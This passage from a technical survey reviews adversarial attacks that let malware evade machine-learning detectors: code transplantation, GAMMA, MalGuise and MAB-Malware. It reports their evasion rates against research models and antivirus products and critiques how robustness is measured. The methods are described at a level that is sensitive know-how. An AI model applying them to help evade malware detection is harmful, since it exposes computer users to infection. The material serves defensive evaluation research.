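The 100% figure excludes apps that the tool failed to modify. If those apps count as failed attacks, the evasion rate against DREBIN was 89.5% at the lower level and 85% at the higher one. Against Sec-SVM, the rates were 80.4% and 73.3%. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in FlowDroid, the analysis software they used, and an attacker with better software could presumably avoid many of them. Still, the failures became more common as the attack had to add more features, so the hardened classifier did make the attack somewhat more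 difficult.

Sec-SVM is meant to force attackers to change more features, and it did. But the apps that evaded it were similar to those that evaded DREBIN in measures such as size, because one piece of transplanted code can add many features at once. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates robustness. Inserting the code was also quick, taking less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes.

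The evidence that the modified apps still work as malware is weaker than the evidence that they evade detection. The researchers installed and started the apps in an emulator, which shows that the apps were not obviously broken but not that they could still do harm. The researchers infer that the apps remain harmful because the added code never runs. For the same reason, the attack shouldn't affect a classifier that observes the running app.

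### Filling unused parts of Windows files

Windows program files have parts that don't affect execution, including most of a header kept for compatibility with DOS, an older operating system. An attacker can also make room for extra bytes by moving the file's contents and correcting the pointers to them. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) tested attacks that place chosen bytes in such areas, using 104 malicious files. The attacks chose the bytes by following the model's gradient when they had full knowledge of the model, and by trial and error, with up to 3,000 queries per file, when they had only its scores.

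They tested MalConv, EMBER's decision trees, and four versions of a deeper byte network that reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file. They set each threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Their results, presented mostly as graphs, show that adding bytes at the end of a file worked fairly well against MalConv but had little effect on the deeper networks, because the additions often lay beyond the first 100 kilobytes. Two new attacks that made room near the start of the file lowered detection for all four deeper networks while altering only about 2% of the bytes these networks read. *secml-malware* (2021), which describes the software library for these attacks, reports that one of the two brought detection close to zero within a few rounds when the attacker had full knowledge.

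EMBER's trees withstood all the attacks that chose individual bytes. Demetrio and colleagues suggest this is because a small share of EMBER's features depends on raw bytes, and these attacks hardly change the others.

One of the new attacks failed against MalConv when it followed the gradient but succeeded when it used only the classifier's scores. The gradient was mostly zero at the positions this attack could change, so it gave no direction to follow, but trying random changes sometimes revealed one. A test that relies on gradients alone can therefore make a classifier seem more robust than it is.

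More training data didn't reliably help either. Two of the deeper networks were trained on 16.3 million files instead of EMBER's 1.1 million, and almost every full-knowledge attack worked better on them. But even before any attack, they detected only about half of EMBER's test malware, compared with 93% to 95% for the other two networks. Their lower robustness may therefore be due more to the mismatch between their training data and the test files than to the amount of training data.

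### Adding benign content

Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020), in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, introduced GAMMA, which copies content from benign programs into malware instead of choosing individual bytes. The copied content never runs. GAMMA looks for a mixture of benign content that lowers the score without making the file much larger:

$$F(s) = f(z \oplus s) + \lambda\, c^{T}s$$

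Each entry of $s$ gives the fraction of one benign section to copy, and $z \oplus s$ is the malware with that content added. The vector $c$ contains the sizes of the benign sections, so $c^{T}s$ is the total amount added, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty per byte. Suppose a file scores 0.9 and adding 400,000 bytes would lower the score to 0.2. With $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, the penalty is 0.4, so the sum of score and penalty falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the addition is worthwhile. If $\lambda$ were $10^{-5}$, the penalty would be 4 and the sum would rise to 4.2, so only a smaller addition could lower it.

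GAMMA minimises $F$ with a genetic algorithm. It starts from several random mixtures and submits the resulting files to the classifier. It then keeps the best mixtures, combines pairs of them, changes a few entries at random and repeats.

The test used 500 malicious files, with up to about 500 queries each. With a low penalty and the content placed in new sections, EMBER's trees detected 14% of the altered files and MalConv detected 4%. Before the attack, the two models had detected 95% and 69% of the larger malware collection the 500 files came from. If the 500 were typical, about 85% of the files EMBER had originally detected evaded it after the attack, and about 94% for MalConv. The attack added an average of 1.2 megabytes per file for EMBER and 0.9 for MalConv. A heavy penalty cut the addition for EMBER to 356 kilobytes, but EMBER then still detected 57% of the files.

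GAMMA did almost as well when it received only verdicts: EMBER still detected 21% of files and MalConv 4%. Adding enough benign content often evades the classifier immediately, and GAMMA can then reduce the amount as long as the verdict stays benign. Random bytes had far less effect than benign content, so the size of the addition can't explain the result.

Demetrio and colleagues also submitted 200 files to VirusTotal after optimising them against EMBER. On average, the number of products that detected a file fell from 46.6 to 34.5. Adding 50 kilobytes of random bytes instead lowered it to 40.8. The effect varied a lot among nine leading products. One detected 93.5% of the original files and 30.5% of the altered ones, while another's detection rate fell only from 83.5% to 73%. The attack used no feedback from these products, so an attacker who could query one directly might do better.

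Demetrio and colleagues did not run the altered files, because adding unused content is designed to leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Skipping this step also makes their attack, GAMMA, fast. An earlier method that tested behaviour in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running suspicious files) needed almost four minutes for 100 queries, while GAMMA made 1,400 in the same time. But the attack would not affect a defence based on behaviour, and Demetrio and colleagues suggest that a defence using a graph of the program's code might also resist such additions.

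### Rewriting code and control flow

Attackers can also target graph-based classifiers by changing the code itself. *Malware Makeover*, by Lucas and colleagues, describes one such attack. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), the attack combines two kinds of change inside functions, rewriting instructions in place and moving code to another part of the file. When the attacker has full knowledge of a byte network, the attack tries random rewrites and keeps those that move the file's representation in the direction that lowers the score. Another version doesn't need the network's weights, because it keeps whichever changes lower the score the network returns.

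*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared *Malware Makeover* with its own attack, MalGuise, on 10,000 malicious files. The targets were MalConv, MalGraph (which Ling had earlier developed with other colleagues) and Magic, a graph neural network that works on control-flow graphs. *Malware Makeover* evaded only 12% to 16% of the time when the classifiers had a false-positive rate of 1%, and 40% to 52% when the rate was 0.1%. These figures come from a competing paper, and Lucas and colleagues designed *Malware Makeover* for byte networks, so it may do better when they run it themselves.

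MalGuise changes both the contents of a control-flow graph's blocks and the connections between them. It splits a block at a function call into three blocks linked by jumps, and the middle block gets extra instructions that have no effect. The program still makes the same call at the same point. The attack uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose which calls to use and which instructions to add. Each sequence of changes is a path through a tree. The search extends a path, gets the classifier's response, and uses it to favour promising paths in later trials.

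The table gives the evasion rates at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%.

| Target | *Malware Makeover*, full knowledge | MalGuise, with scores | MalGuise, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalGraph | 15.6% / 52.3% | 97.5% / 97.8% | 96.8% / 96.5% |
| Magic | 12.8% / 40.1% | 99.3% / 99.4% | 99.3% / 99.1% |
| MalConv | 12.0% / 39.7% | 34.4% / 97.4% | 31.4% / 88.0% |

MalGuise did much worse against MalConv at the looser setting. When Ling and colleagues limited it to adding the instructions that had most often succeeded, its evasion rate with access to the classifier's scores rose from 34.4% to 97.8%. They seem to have chosen those instructions using results on the same test files, so the improvement may be smaller on new malware.

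MalGuise had to combine its two kinds of change to work well against the two graph models, MalGraph and Magic. When it only added instructions or only split blocks, it evaded them less than 5% of the time. It rarely had to change much of the program. One altered block was enough for 61% of the files that evaded Magic, and over 98% of all successful files had at most four altered blocks.

Ling and colleagues also tested MalGuise against five antivirus products, using 1,000 malicious files. Evasion rates ranged from 11.3% to 70.6%, with four of the five above 30%. Limiting the added instructions to the most successful ones raised the range slightly, to between 13.4% and 75.0%. The researchers describe the product with the highest rate as based on machine learning. Against the other four, at least 88% of the files that evaded detection needed only one altered block.

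These rates are well below those for the research models, but they are high for an attack that changes so little of each file. For comparison, Ling and colleagues tried three ordinary packing and obfuscation tools on the research models, and the tools achieved rates of at most 3.3% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Learning which changes work

MalGuise searches for a new sequence of changes for each file. Song, Li and colleagues (2020) argue in *MAB-Malware* that an attacker can save much of this effort by remembering what worked on earlier files. Their attack changes the structure of Windows files, for example by adding or renaming sections, and needs only the classifier's verdicts.

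The attack treats the choice of changes as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. Each machine is one kind of change together with its content, such as a new section filled with particular data. For each change, the attack draws a random success rate from the range that its record makes plausible, then picks the change with the highest draw. Suppose that one change has worked on six files out of ten, while another has failed on the only file where it was tried. The attack usually chooses the first but occasionally tries the second, because one failure is weak evidence that a change doesn't work.

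When a file evades the classifier, the attack removes its changes one at a time to find out which were necessary, then tries to replace each remaining change with a smaller one. Song and colleagues found that one or two changes were usually enough and that the order seldom mattered. The MalGuise results are consistent with this, since limiting that attack to two changes still gave evasion rates above 97%.

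With 5,000 malicious files, the attack evaded two research models 74% to 97% of the time and three commercial antivirus engines 32% to 48% of the time. More than 80% of attacks carried over from one research model to another, but fewer than 7% carried over between research models and commercial engines. An attacker may therefore need feedback from a particular product to evade it.

### How far the rates can be compared

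The next table sets the attacks side by side. The GAMMA rates are the estimates calculated above.

| Attack | What it changes | Feedback | Targets and evasion rates | How the researchers checked behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code transplantation | adds benign Android code that never runs | full knowledge | DREBIN and Sec-SVM: 100% of apps modified without errors, 73–90% if errors count as failures | by construction; apps installed and started |
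| Adversarial EXEmples | bytes in areas that don't run | full knowledge or scores | byte networks: often high; EMBER: little effect | by construction; not every file run |
| GAMMA | adds benign content that never runs | scores or verdicts | EMBER: about 85%; MalConv: about 94% | by construction |
| *Malware Makeover*, as tested by Ling | instructions and their location | full knowledge | three research models: 12–52% | sandbox; 39–51% of evasive files passed |
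| MalGuise | control flow and added instructions | scores or verdicts | three research models: 31–99%; five products: 11–75% | sandbox; 92–93% of evasive files passed |
| MAB-Malware | file structure and content | verdicts | two research models: 74–97%; three commercial engines: 32–48% | behaviour check on each evasive file |

The attacks can't be ranked by their evasion rates, partly because the thresholds differ. GAMMA's tests used thresholds with false-positive rates of 3.5% and 3.9%. The thresholds would have been higher, and the attack easier, at the 0.1% rate that many detection tasks require. In the *Malware Makeover* and MalGuise results, the same attack on the same model sometimes succeeded about three times as often at 0.1% as at 1%.

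The number of evasive files that still work can change the picture even more. Ling and colleagues ran a random tenth of the evasive files in a sandbox and compared the calls that each original and its altered version made to Windows. If $a$ and $a'$ are the two sequences of calls, the difference between them is

$$d = \frac{\text{edit distance}(a, a')}{\max(|a|, |a'|)}$$

The edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. If the original makes 100 calls and the altered version makes the same calls plus five more, $d$ is $5/105$, or about 0.05. Malware can behave differently each time it runs, so the researchers ran each original twice and set the limit at the value that 99.5% of these pairs of runs stayed below.

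By this test, 91.7% to 93.5% of MalGuise's evasive files kept their behaviour, so the attack turned roughly 90% to 93% of the malware that the two graph models had detected into working, undetected files. *Malware Makeover*'s best result was about 26%, half its headline rate. Most of MalGuise's failures involved malware that stores extra data outside the official file format or doesn't handle function calls in the standard way.

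However, the test is rather lenient. Malware that recognises the sandbox and does nothing will produce much the same record before and after the change, even if the altered version would fail on a real computer. The limit is also high enough that all but the most erratic originals would stay within it if two runs of the same program were compared.

Results for the same attack and model also differ between studies. At a 1% false-positive rate, MalGuise's evasion rate against MalGraph was 15 percentage points lower in the *PhantomCall* experiments, which used newer malware, than Ling and colleagues report. SRL, however, did far better in the *PhantomCall* experiments than in Ling's, where it evaded MalGraph only 2.4% of the time at the same false-positive rate.

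Ling and colleagues tested MalGuise's robustness to preprocessing by running a tool that removes useless instructions and simplifies control flow before each file reached the classifier. This lowered the evasion rate, but most attacks still succeeded. When the attacker could see the classifier's scores and the false-positive rate was 1%, the evasion rate fell from 97.5% to 80.3% for MalGraph, from 99.3% to 93.9% for Magic, and from 97.8% to 74.6% for MalConv.

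They also wrote two rules to look for traces of MalGuise. The first looks for executable code outside the usual section, and it flagged 70.2% of the altered files and 5.7% of benign ones. The second looks for a function call followed by do-nothing instructions and a jump. It flagged 96.9% of the altered files but also 52.2% of the benign ones. Requiring both signs lowered the false-positive rate to 2.95%, which is still too high for most scanners, and detection to 67.8%.

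## What does a robustness score measure?

Two research groups could run the same attack on the same detector and correctly report evasion rates of 40% and 55% because they counted different files. The rate also depends on the detector's threshold, the attacker's budget and the choice of attack, so a low rate can mean either that the detector is robust or that the test was easy.

### One experiment, several scores

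Suppose that a detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files. Researchers transform those 900, and 450 of the new versions escape detection. When the researchers run the 450, only 360 still do what the original malware did. These counts support at least four scores:

| What the score counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detected malware that escapes after transformation | 450 / 900 | 50% |
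| The same, but only if the new version still works | 360 / 900 | 40% |
| All malware that ends up undetected | (100 + 450) / 1,000 | 55% |
| The same, leaving out new versions that no longer work | (100 + 360) / 1,000 | 46% |

The 50% is the usual evasion rate. The 40% is closer to what the attacker has gained because it excludes broken files, which are useless. The last two scores include the 100 files that the detector missed before any transformation, which matter just as much to the person whose computer they infect.

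Researchers usually leave those 100 files out because the attack didn't cause the detector to miss them. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), for instance, calculates evasion rates only on malware that a detector had caught before the attack. The malware it had already missed lowers its F1 instead (the F-score from the earlier comparison of Android detectors). Leaving out these files isolates the effect of the attack, but it can make a poor detector look robust. Suppose a second detector catches only the 500 most obvious of the 1,000 files, and 150 of those then escape. Its evasion rate is 30%, well below the first detector's 50%, yet it leaves 650 files undetected instead of 550.

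One remedy is to attack every detector with the same malware. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) compared nine versions of a Windows detector using only the files that all nine had caught. This makes the comparison fairer, but the weakest detector largely determines which files remain. The dataset has 1,337 malicious files for September 2024, of which only 54 were caught by all nine versions at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. These are the files that the detectors recognise most confidently, so the evasion rates are probably lower than they would be for ordinary malware.

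How monthly results are combined can also change a score. If one of two detected files escapes in January and ten of 100 escape in February, the average of the monthly rates is 30%, but the rate over all 102 files is 11%. Herzog and colleagues averaged the monthly rates in one experiment but pooled the files in another because some detectors caught only a handful of malicious apps per month.

### Settings that make an attack easier or harder

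The threshold has a large effect, as the MalGuise results showed. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the same attack on the same hardened detector succeeded 40% of the time at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%, though the set of attacked files also changed with the threshold. Researchers have to choose the threshold without looking at the test files. Arp, Quiring and colleagues warn in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) that an operator may not be able to reproduce a threshold chosen on test data, so the detector may do worse in practice.

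The number of queries matters because most attacks work by trial and error. Suppose each query has an independent 1% chance of evading the detector. An attacker would succeed about 39% of the time with 50 queries and about 99% of the time with 500. Real queries aren't independent, since the attacker learns from earlier ones, but a detector that withstands 50 queries may still fail against 500.

A robustness score also depends on how many features the attack may change. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, attacked PAD-SMA, a defence for Android detectors. Their attack succeeded 36.34% of the time when it changed fewer than ten features, and a researcher who tested only that limit could call the defence fairly robust. The success rate rose to 89.79% with a limit of 50 features and 94.56% with no limit.

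Researchers often leave packed malware out of robustness tests because their tools may corrupt it. But most malware in Aghakhani and colleagues' data was packed, so a score for unpacked files may be a poor guide to robustness on the files that a scanner usually encounters. The score could overstate or understate that robustness. It might understate it for a detector that treats packing as a sign of malware, because adding benign content to a packed file doesn't remove the traces of the packer.

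To save effort, some researchers use a transferred attack, in which they prepare files against one model and test them on another. In the MAB-Malware experiments, fewer than 7% of successful attacks carried over between research models and commercial engines. A detector may therefore catch files prepared against a different model simply because the two models differ.

### The same detector under different attacks

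Herzog and colleagues measured how much evasion rates depend on the choice of attacker. Each of their five attackers adds code fragments from benign apps to Android malware, up to 100 per app. The attackers differ in how they choose the fragments. The table gives the evasion rates for DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses DREBIN's features, and the averages for all the detectors whose design doesn't rule out such attacks.

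| How the attacker chooses fragments | DeepDrebin | Average |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 49.5% | 62.3% |
| At random among fragments that add a feature the detector uses | 76.8% | 82.8% |
| With a search tree guided by queries (AdvDroidZero) | 30.2% | 61.3% |
| At random, keeping those that lower the score (EvadeDroid) | 99.4% | 89.5% |
| With full knowledge of the model | 100.0% | 96.4% |

AdvDroidZero did worse against DeepDrebin than random choice. A paper that tested only this attack could report that DeepDrebin stops about 70% of evasion attempts, even though another query-based attack almost always succeeds. The researchers calculated the added code's effects from precomputed features, so these rates don't establish that an app with 100 added fragments would still run.

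Li and colleagues found an even larger gap. Their detector, AdvDA, turns each Windows file into an image. MalGuise, which rewrites the file's control flow, evaded it 13% of the time on average. PGD, which uses the model's gradient to alter the pixels slightly, evaded it every time. The same MalGuise code evaded MalConv more than 90% of the time, so a faulty copy of the attack doesn't seem to explain its low rate against AdvDA. Li and colleagues think that rewriting a few places in a file changes too little of the image to affect the network much. PGD alters the image without producing a program that matches it, so its 100% rate doesn't establish that real files could evade the detector.

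### Why a defence needs its own attack

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it with existing attacks, which were not designed to defeat it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that they should also try an adaptive attack, which is one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. If the researchers then change the defence, they need a new attack. The paper compares the final attack to the test data that researchers hold back when training a model.

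Suppose that a developer adds a second model to a malware detector, to flag files that look manipulated. An attack that ignores the second model may get past the detector and still trigger the flag. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi call this an oblivious attack. An adaptive attack looks for a change that satisfies both models at once:

$$f(z') = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad g(z') \leq \tau$$

Here $f(z') = 0$ means the detector labels the altered program $z'$ as benign, $g$ is the second model's suspicion score, and $\tau$ is the score above which the second model flags the program. A defence that stops every oblivious attack may fail against an attacker who takes $g$ into account.

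Even a deliberate attempt at an adaptive attack can be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences, although the papers introducing those defences already included adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the researchers conclude that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

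The malware defence PAD-SMA, for example, kept its accuracy above 83.45% in an earlier evaluation against 15 gradient-based attacks with no limit on the number of changes. This implies that each attack succeeded less than 16.55% of the time. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi then tested it with a new attack that succeeded 94.56% of the time. PGD, an existing method, also reached 79.90% in their tests. They attribute the low success rates in earlier evaluations to attacks that ran for too few steps, used the same settings against every defence, and handled binary features badly.

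Many Android classifiers take a list of zeros and ones as input, but a gradient-based attack treats the entries as continuous numbers and rounds them at the end. If the attack raises an entry from 0 to 0.3, ordinary rounding turns it back into 0 and the change disappears. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tried a different way of rounding the output of one well-known attack, CW. Its success rate against an undefended network rose from 49.45% to 100%. In other words, a network with no defence at all had looked about half robust because of a rounding rule. (They tested altered feature vectors, so the rates for real apps could be lower.)

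Researchers who run several attacks also have to decide how to combine the results. Suppose that two attacks each evade a detector with 30 of 100 files, and that ten files are the same in both sets. The better attack has a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who tries both gets 50 files through. If $e_a(x)$ is 1 when attack $a$ succeeds on file $x$ and 0 otherwise, then

$$\max_a \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_x e_a(x) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \max_a \, e_a(x)$$

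In the example, the best single attack succeeds on 30% of files. Choosing the best attack for each file raises the success rate to 50%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends the per-file measure, because a real attacker needs only one working version of a file.

Arp and colleagues give similar advice for security research in general, which is to assume an adversary who targets the proposed system specifically and, where possible, knows everything about it. They found that more than half of the 30 prominent security papers they reviewed treated attackers inadequately.

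### A common test for Windows detectors

Adaptive attacks are hard to combine with fair comparison, because a benchmark needs to use the same attacks on every detector. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) prioritized comparability in *EXE-Bench*, training 30 Windows detectors on the same files and scoring them all with the same formulas.

One detector uses boosted decision trees on EMBER's features. Five are neural networks that learn from a file's bytes without hand-chosen features:

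- MalConv, which reads up to two megabytes
- AvastConv and NGramConv, which each read the first 512 kilobytes
- BBDnn, which reads the first 100 kilobytes
- ResNet18, an image-recognition network that receives the file as a small grey picture

The other 24 are certified versions of the first four networks. They use methods designed to prove that small enough changes can't alter a verdict.

Ponte and colleagues obtained 749,986 labelled files from EMBER's 2017 collection and randomly assigned 80% to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing. They set the thresholds for a false-positive rate of 1%, except for the certified models, because those decide by majority vote and a new threshold could interfere with it.

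The robustness test applied three attacks to 5,000 unpacked programs from the test set. All three insert or overwrite content without changing the program's code. One overwrites the obsolete DOS header, and another inserts 4,096 bytes between the headers and the first section. The third, GAMMA, adds sections copied from benign programs. In this test it could add up to 50 sections, with no penalty for size. Each attack could make up to 500 queries per file.

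They measured the size of a change by the edit distance $d(x, x')$ between the original $x$ and the altered file $x'$, counted in bytes. For a set $D$ of altered files, the detection rate at distance $\epsilon$ is

$$DR_\epsilon(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x'_i) = 1 \;\text{and}\; d(x_i, x'_i) \leq \epsilon\right]$$

The sum counts the altered files that the detector still flags and whose edit distance is at most $\epsilon$. The robustness score is the area under the curve that this rate traces as $\epsilon$ grows, divided by the largest possible area:

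$$R(f) = \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} DR_\epsilon(f)\, d\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the largest edit distance that any attack produced on any model. A score near 1 is meant to indicate a robust detector and a score near 0 a fragile one.

*EXE-Bench* also scores F1 on the test set, F1 on newer files, and speed. The speed score is $e^{-t}$, where $t$ is the average number of seconds per file. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four scores. The table shows some of the results.

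| Detector | Overall | F1 on test set | F1 on newer files | Robustness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on EMBER features | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| BBDnn | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| BBDnn, certified by splitting files into fixed chunks | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| MalConv | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| NGramConv | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
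| ResNet18 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| BBDnn, certified by deleting random bytes | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

We can infer almost nothing about the seven detectors' robustness from their accuracy on the test set. Their F1 scores are all between 0.96 and 0.99, while their robustness scores range from 0.01 to 0.80. The boosted trees come first in every column except speed, and Ponte and colleagues conclude that detectors using features chosen by experts still have advantages over networks that learn from bytes.

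The overall score gives speed the same weight as robustness, which strongly affects the rankings. ResNet18 failed against even the weakest attacks, but it ranks above a certified detector with a robustness score of 0.61 because that detector needs about three seconds per file. When Ponte and colleagues left speed out, the certified detector rose from 22nd place to fourth. Their dashboard lets users choose their own weights.

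### What the robustness score hides

Averaging over edit distance gives large changes most of the weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest change is five million bytes. Detector A catches every file with a change of up to 100,000 bytes and half of the files with larger changes. Detector B catches none of the files with small changes but 60% of the rest. Their areas are

$$R_A = 0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0.5 = 0.51, \qquad R_B = 0.02 \times 0 + 0.98 \times 0.6 = 0.59$$

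B gets the better score even though a small change always evades it. The second attack's 4,096 bytes would cover less than 0.1% of the scale. A logarithmic scale, on which each tenfold increase in size counts equally, would give small changes more weight.

Another problem with the printed formula for the detection rate is that it divides by all altered files, including those with changes larger than $\epsilon$. If 200 of 1,000 altered files have changes within the limit and the detector catches 180 of them, it has caught 90%, but the formula gives 18%. As printed, the rate cannot fall as the limit grows, even though the curve is supposed to show how detection declines under stronger attacks. Ponte and colleagues may have calculated the rate differently, for example by dividing only by the files within the limit.

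The researchers also saved every altered file, whether or not it had evaded its target, and tested it on all the other detectors. If a detector's score includes all these files, it is based mostly on files made to evade other detectors, and many of those files failed against their original targets too. The score is then an average over all attempts, although an attacker needs only one altered version of each file to succeed.

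This may help explain a disagreement with an earlier result. When Demetrio and colleagues introduced GAMMA, the EMBER trees detected only 14% of the altered files under the attack's strongest settings, yet *EXE-Bench* gives such trees a robustness score of 0.80. Some of the added sections in *EXE-Bench* were empty, which would have weakened the attack, and the two groups trained their models separately. The threshold can't be the reason, because Demetrio and colleagues allowed more false positives, which should have made evasion harder. Whatever the cause, a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that an attacker fails 80% of the time.

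An input limit may explain much of BBDnn's score of 0.79, as Ponte and colleagues acknowledge. The network processes only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, and GAMMA often puts its new content after that point. In the *Adversarial EXEmples* experiments, attacks that made room near the start of the file did much better against networks with the same limit. An attacker who knew about the limit would put the new content within the first 100 kilobytes.

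Ponte and colleagues tested the certified models only with transferred attacks, because attacking them directly would have taken too long. A model that needs three seconds per verdict would take about 25 minutes to answer 500 queries, or roughly 87 days for 5,000 files handled one at a time. This easier test probably makes the certified models look more robust than they are, yet all six certified versions of BBDnn still scored below the ordinary version. Ponte and colleagues suggest that these models classify a file from many partial views, and that the benign content GAMMA adds can fill enough of the views to decide the vote.

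*EXE-Bench* scores measure resistance to added and overwritten content. They don't apply to attacks such as MalGuise or PhantomCall, because no attack in the benchmark rewrites a program's code. Ponte and colleagues left out *Malware Makeover*, which requires commercial software, and MAB-Malware, which they say is known to corrupt files. They also left out detectors that use control-flow or call graphs and models trained on transformed malware.

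ResNet18, an image-based detector, has one of the two lowest robustness scores in *EXE-Bench*, and Ponte and colleagues advise against using image-based detectors at all. AdvDA is built on the same kind of network, yet MalGuise evaded it only 13% of the time. The two detectors were trained differently, so the results don't contradict each other, but a ranking based on MalGuise might well have put the image network much higher.

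### How sampling inflates accuracy

An evasion rate covers only the malware that a detector catches before the attack, so how much it still catches afterward also depends on its original detection rate. If the detector in the first example caught only 600 of 1,000 newer files and its evasion rate stayed at 50%, it would detect 300 after the attack instead of 450. Published detection rates are often too high for this calculation because researchers test on files that resemble the training data too closely.

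In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how the choice of training and test apps affects the scores of two malware classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. They used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, of which about 10% were malware. When they split the apps at random into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine, DREBIN's F1 was 0.91 and MaMaDroid's was 0.83. When they trained only on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32, respectively.

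A random split lets a classifier train on malware from 2016 and then be tested on malware from 2015. It also tends to put members of the same malware family in both the training and test sets. In real use, new families appear that were not in the classifier's training data.

A high share of malware in the test set can also inflate F1. Among 100 malicious and 900 benign apps, a detector that catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of benign apps raises 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so its precision is 67% and its F1 is 0.77. Among 900 malicious and 100 benign apps, the same detector raises 810 correct alarms and five false ones, and its F1 is 0.94. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware, although Pendlebury and colleagues estimate the real share on Android at about 10%.

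"TESSERACT: Eliminating Experimental Bias in Malware Classification across Space and Time" proposes three rules for a realistic test. All training files must be older than all test files. Malicious and benign files that are tested together must come from the same period, since a classifier might otherwise learn to tell old versions of Android from new ones instead of detecting malware. The test set must contain a realistic share of malware.

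To summarise performance over $N$ test periods in one number, they use the area under time:

$$AUT = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{s_1}{2} + s_2 + \dots + s_{N-1} + \frac{s_N}{2}\right)$$

where $s_k$ is the score, such as F1, in period $k$. Over 24 months, the AUT for F1 was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for DeepDrebin. The published scores would have put MaMaDroid first. DREBIN did better than DeepDrebin for the first few months, so the best choice also depends on how often the operator retrains.

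In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the work with 259,230 apps from five years and added case studies of Windows programs and PDF files. They again found that realistic testing could cut performance on Android by up to half. Performance declined less over time for Windows programs and PDF files.

In *EXE-Bench*, the boosted trees' score fell from 0.99 to 0.78 on newer Windows files, but this drop is harder to interpret. The newer files come from a different collection, which may explain part of the drop. Ponte and colleagues dated the files by their internal timestamps, which malware writers can fake. They also weighted each period by its number of files, because AUT counts a period with two files as much as one with 100. But about 43% of their files are from the last period, in early 2022, so that period largely determines the score.

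Bias can also come from where researchers collect their files. Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 benign apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores, and DREBIN caught 96.4% of the malware. It caught only 84.6% when the malware also came from Google Play. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% because most of the apps were benign, so reporting only accuracy would have hidden the problem.

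The web address of Google Play was one of the five features that DREBIN most strongly associated with benign apps. The classifier had partly learned to identify which store an app came from. This also weakens robustness because an attacker can add a web address to an app far more easily than remove its malicious code.

Arp and colleagues looked for ten kinds of mistake in 30 papers and found at least three in each. Unrepresentative data at least partly affected 90% of the papers, and 73% used information in training that would not have been available in practice.

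### Accuracy over time and robustness to attack

A detector that is good at catching new malware may still be easy to evade. Herzog and colleagues tested detectors on Android apps from July 2022 to December 2024, updating each one every month with 400 newly labelled apps. They then used full knowledge of each model to try to alter the malware it had caught so that it would evade detection.

| Detector | F1 over 30 months | Evasion rate |
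|---|---|---|
| DeepSets, without a guarantee | 48.1% | 96.5% |
| DRMD | 43.6% | 100% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% |
| Random forest | 38.3% | 100% |
| RAMDA | 36.3% | 64.4% |
| DREBIN | 30.5% | 100% |
| MonoGBT | 23.9% | 0% |
| DeepDrebin+ | 13.1% | 0% |

The attacks almost always evaded the most accurate detector and never evaded the least accurate one. MalSets, MonoGBT and DeepDrebin+ have a 0% evasion rate because, by design, adding features to an app can never make it look less malicious to them. Herzog and colleagues didn't test attacks that remove or disguise features, which this guarantee doesn't cover. MalSets and the random forest have nearly the same F1 but opposite evasion rates, so measuring accuracy over time can't replace testing with attacks.

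The two properties differ because concept drift and attacks change programs in different ways. When malware authors adopt a new library or a new version of Android, they alter many features at once, usually without regard to a particular classifier's weights. The classifier can still do well if the old warning signs remain common enough. An attacker who knows the weights instead looks for the combination of changes that the classifier handles worst, however rare it is in ordinary apps. Monthly updates help the classifier with the average new app but may not eliminate such combinations.

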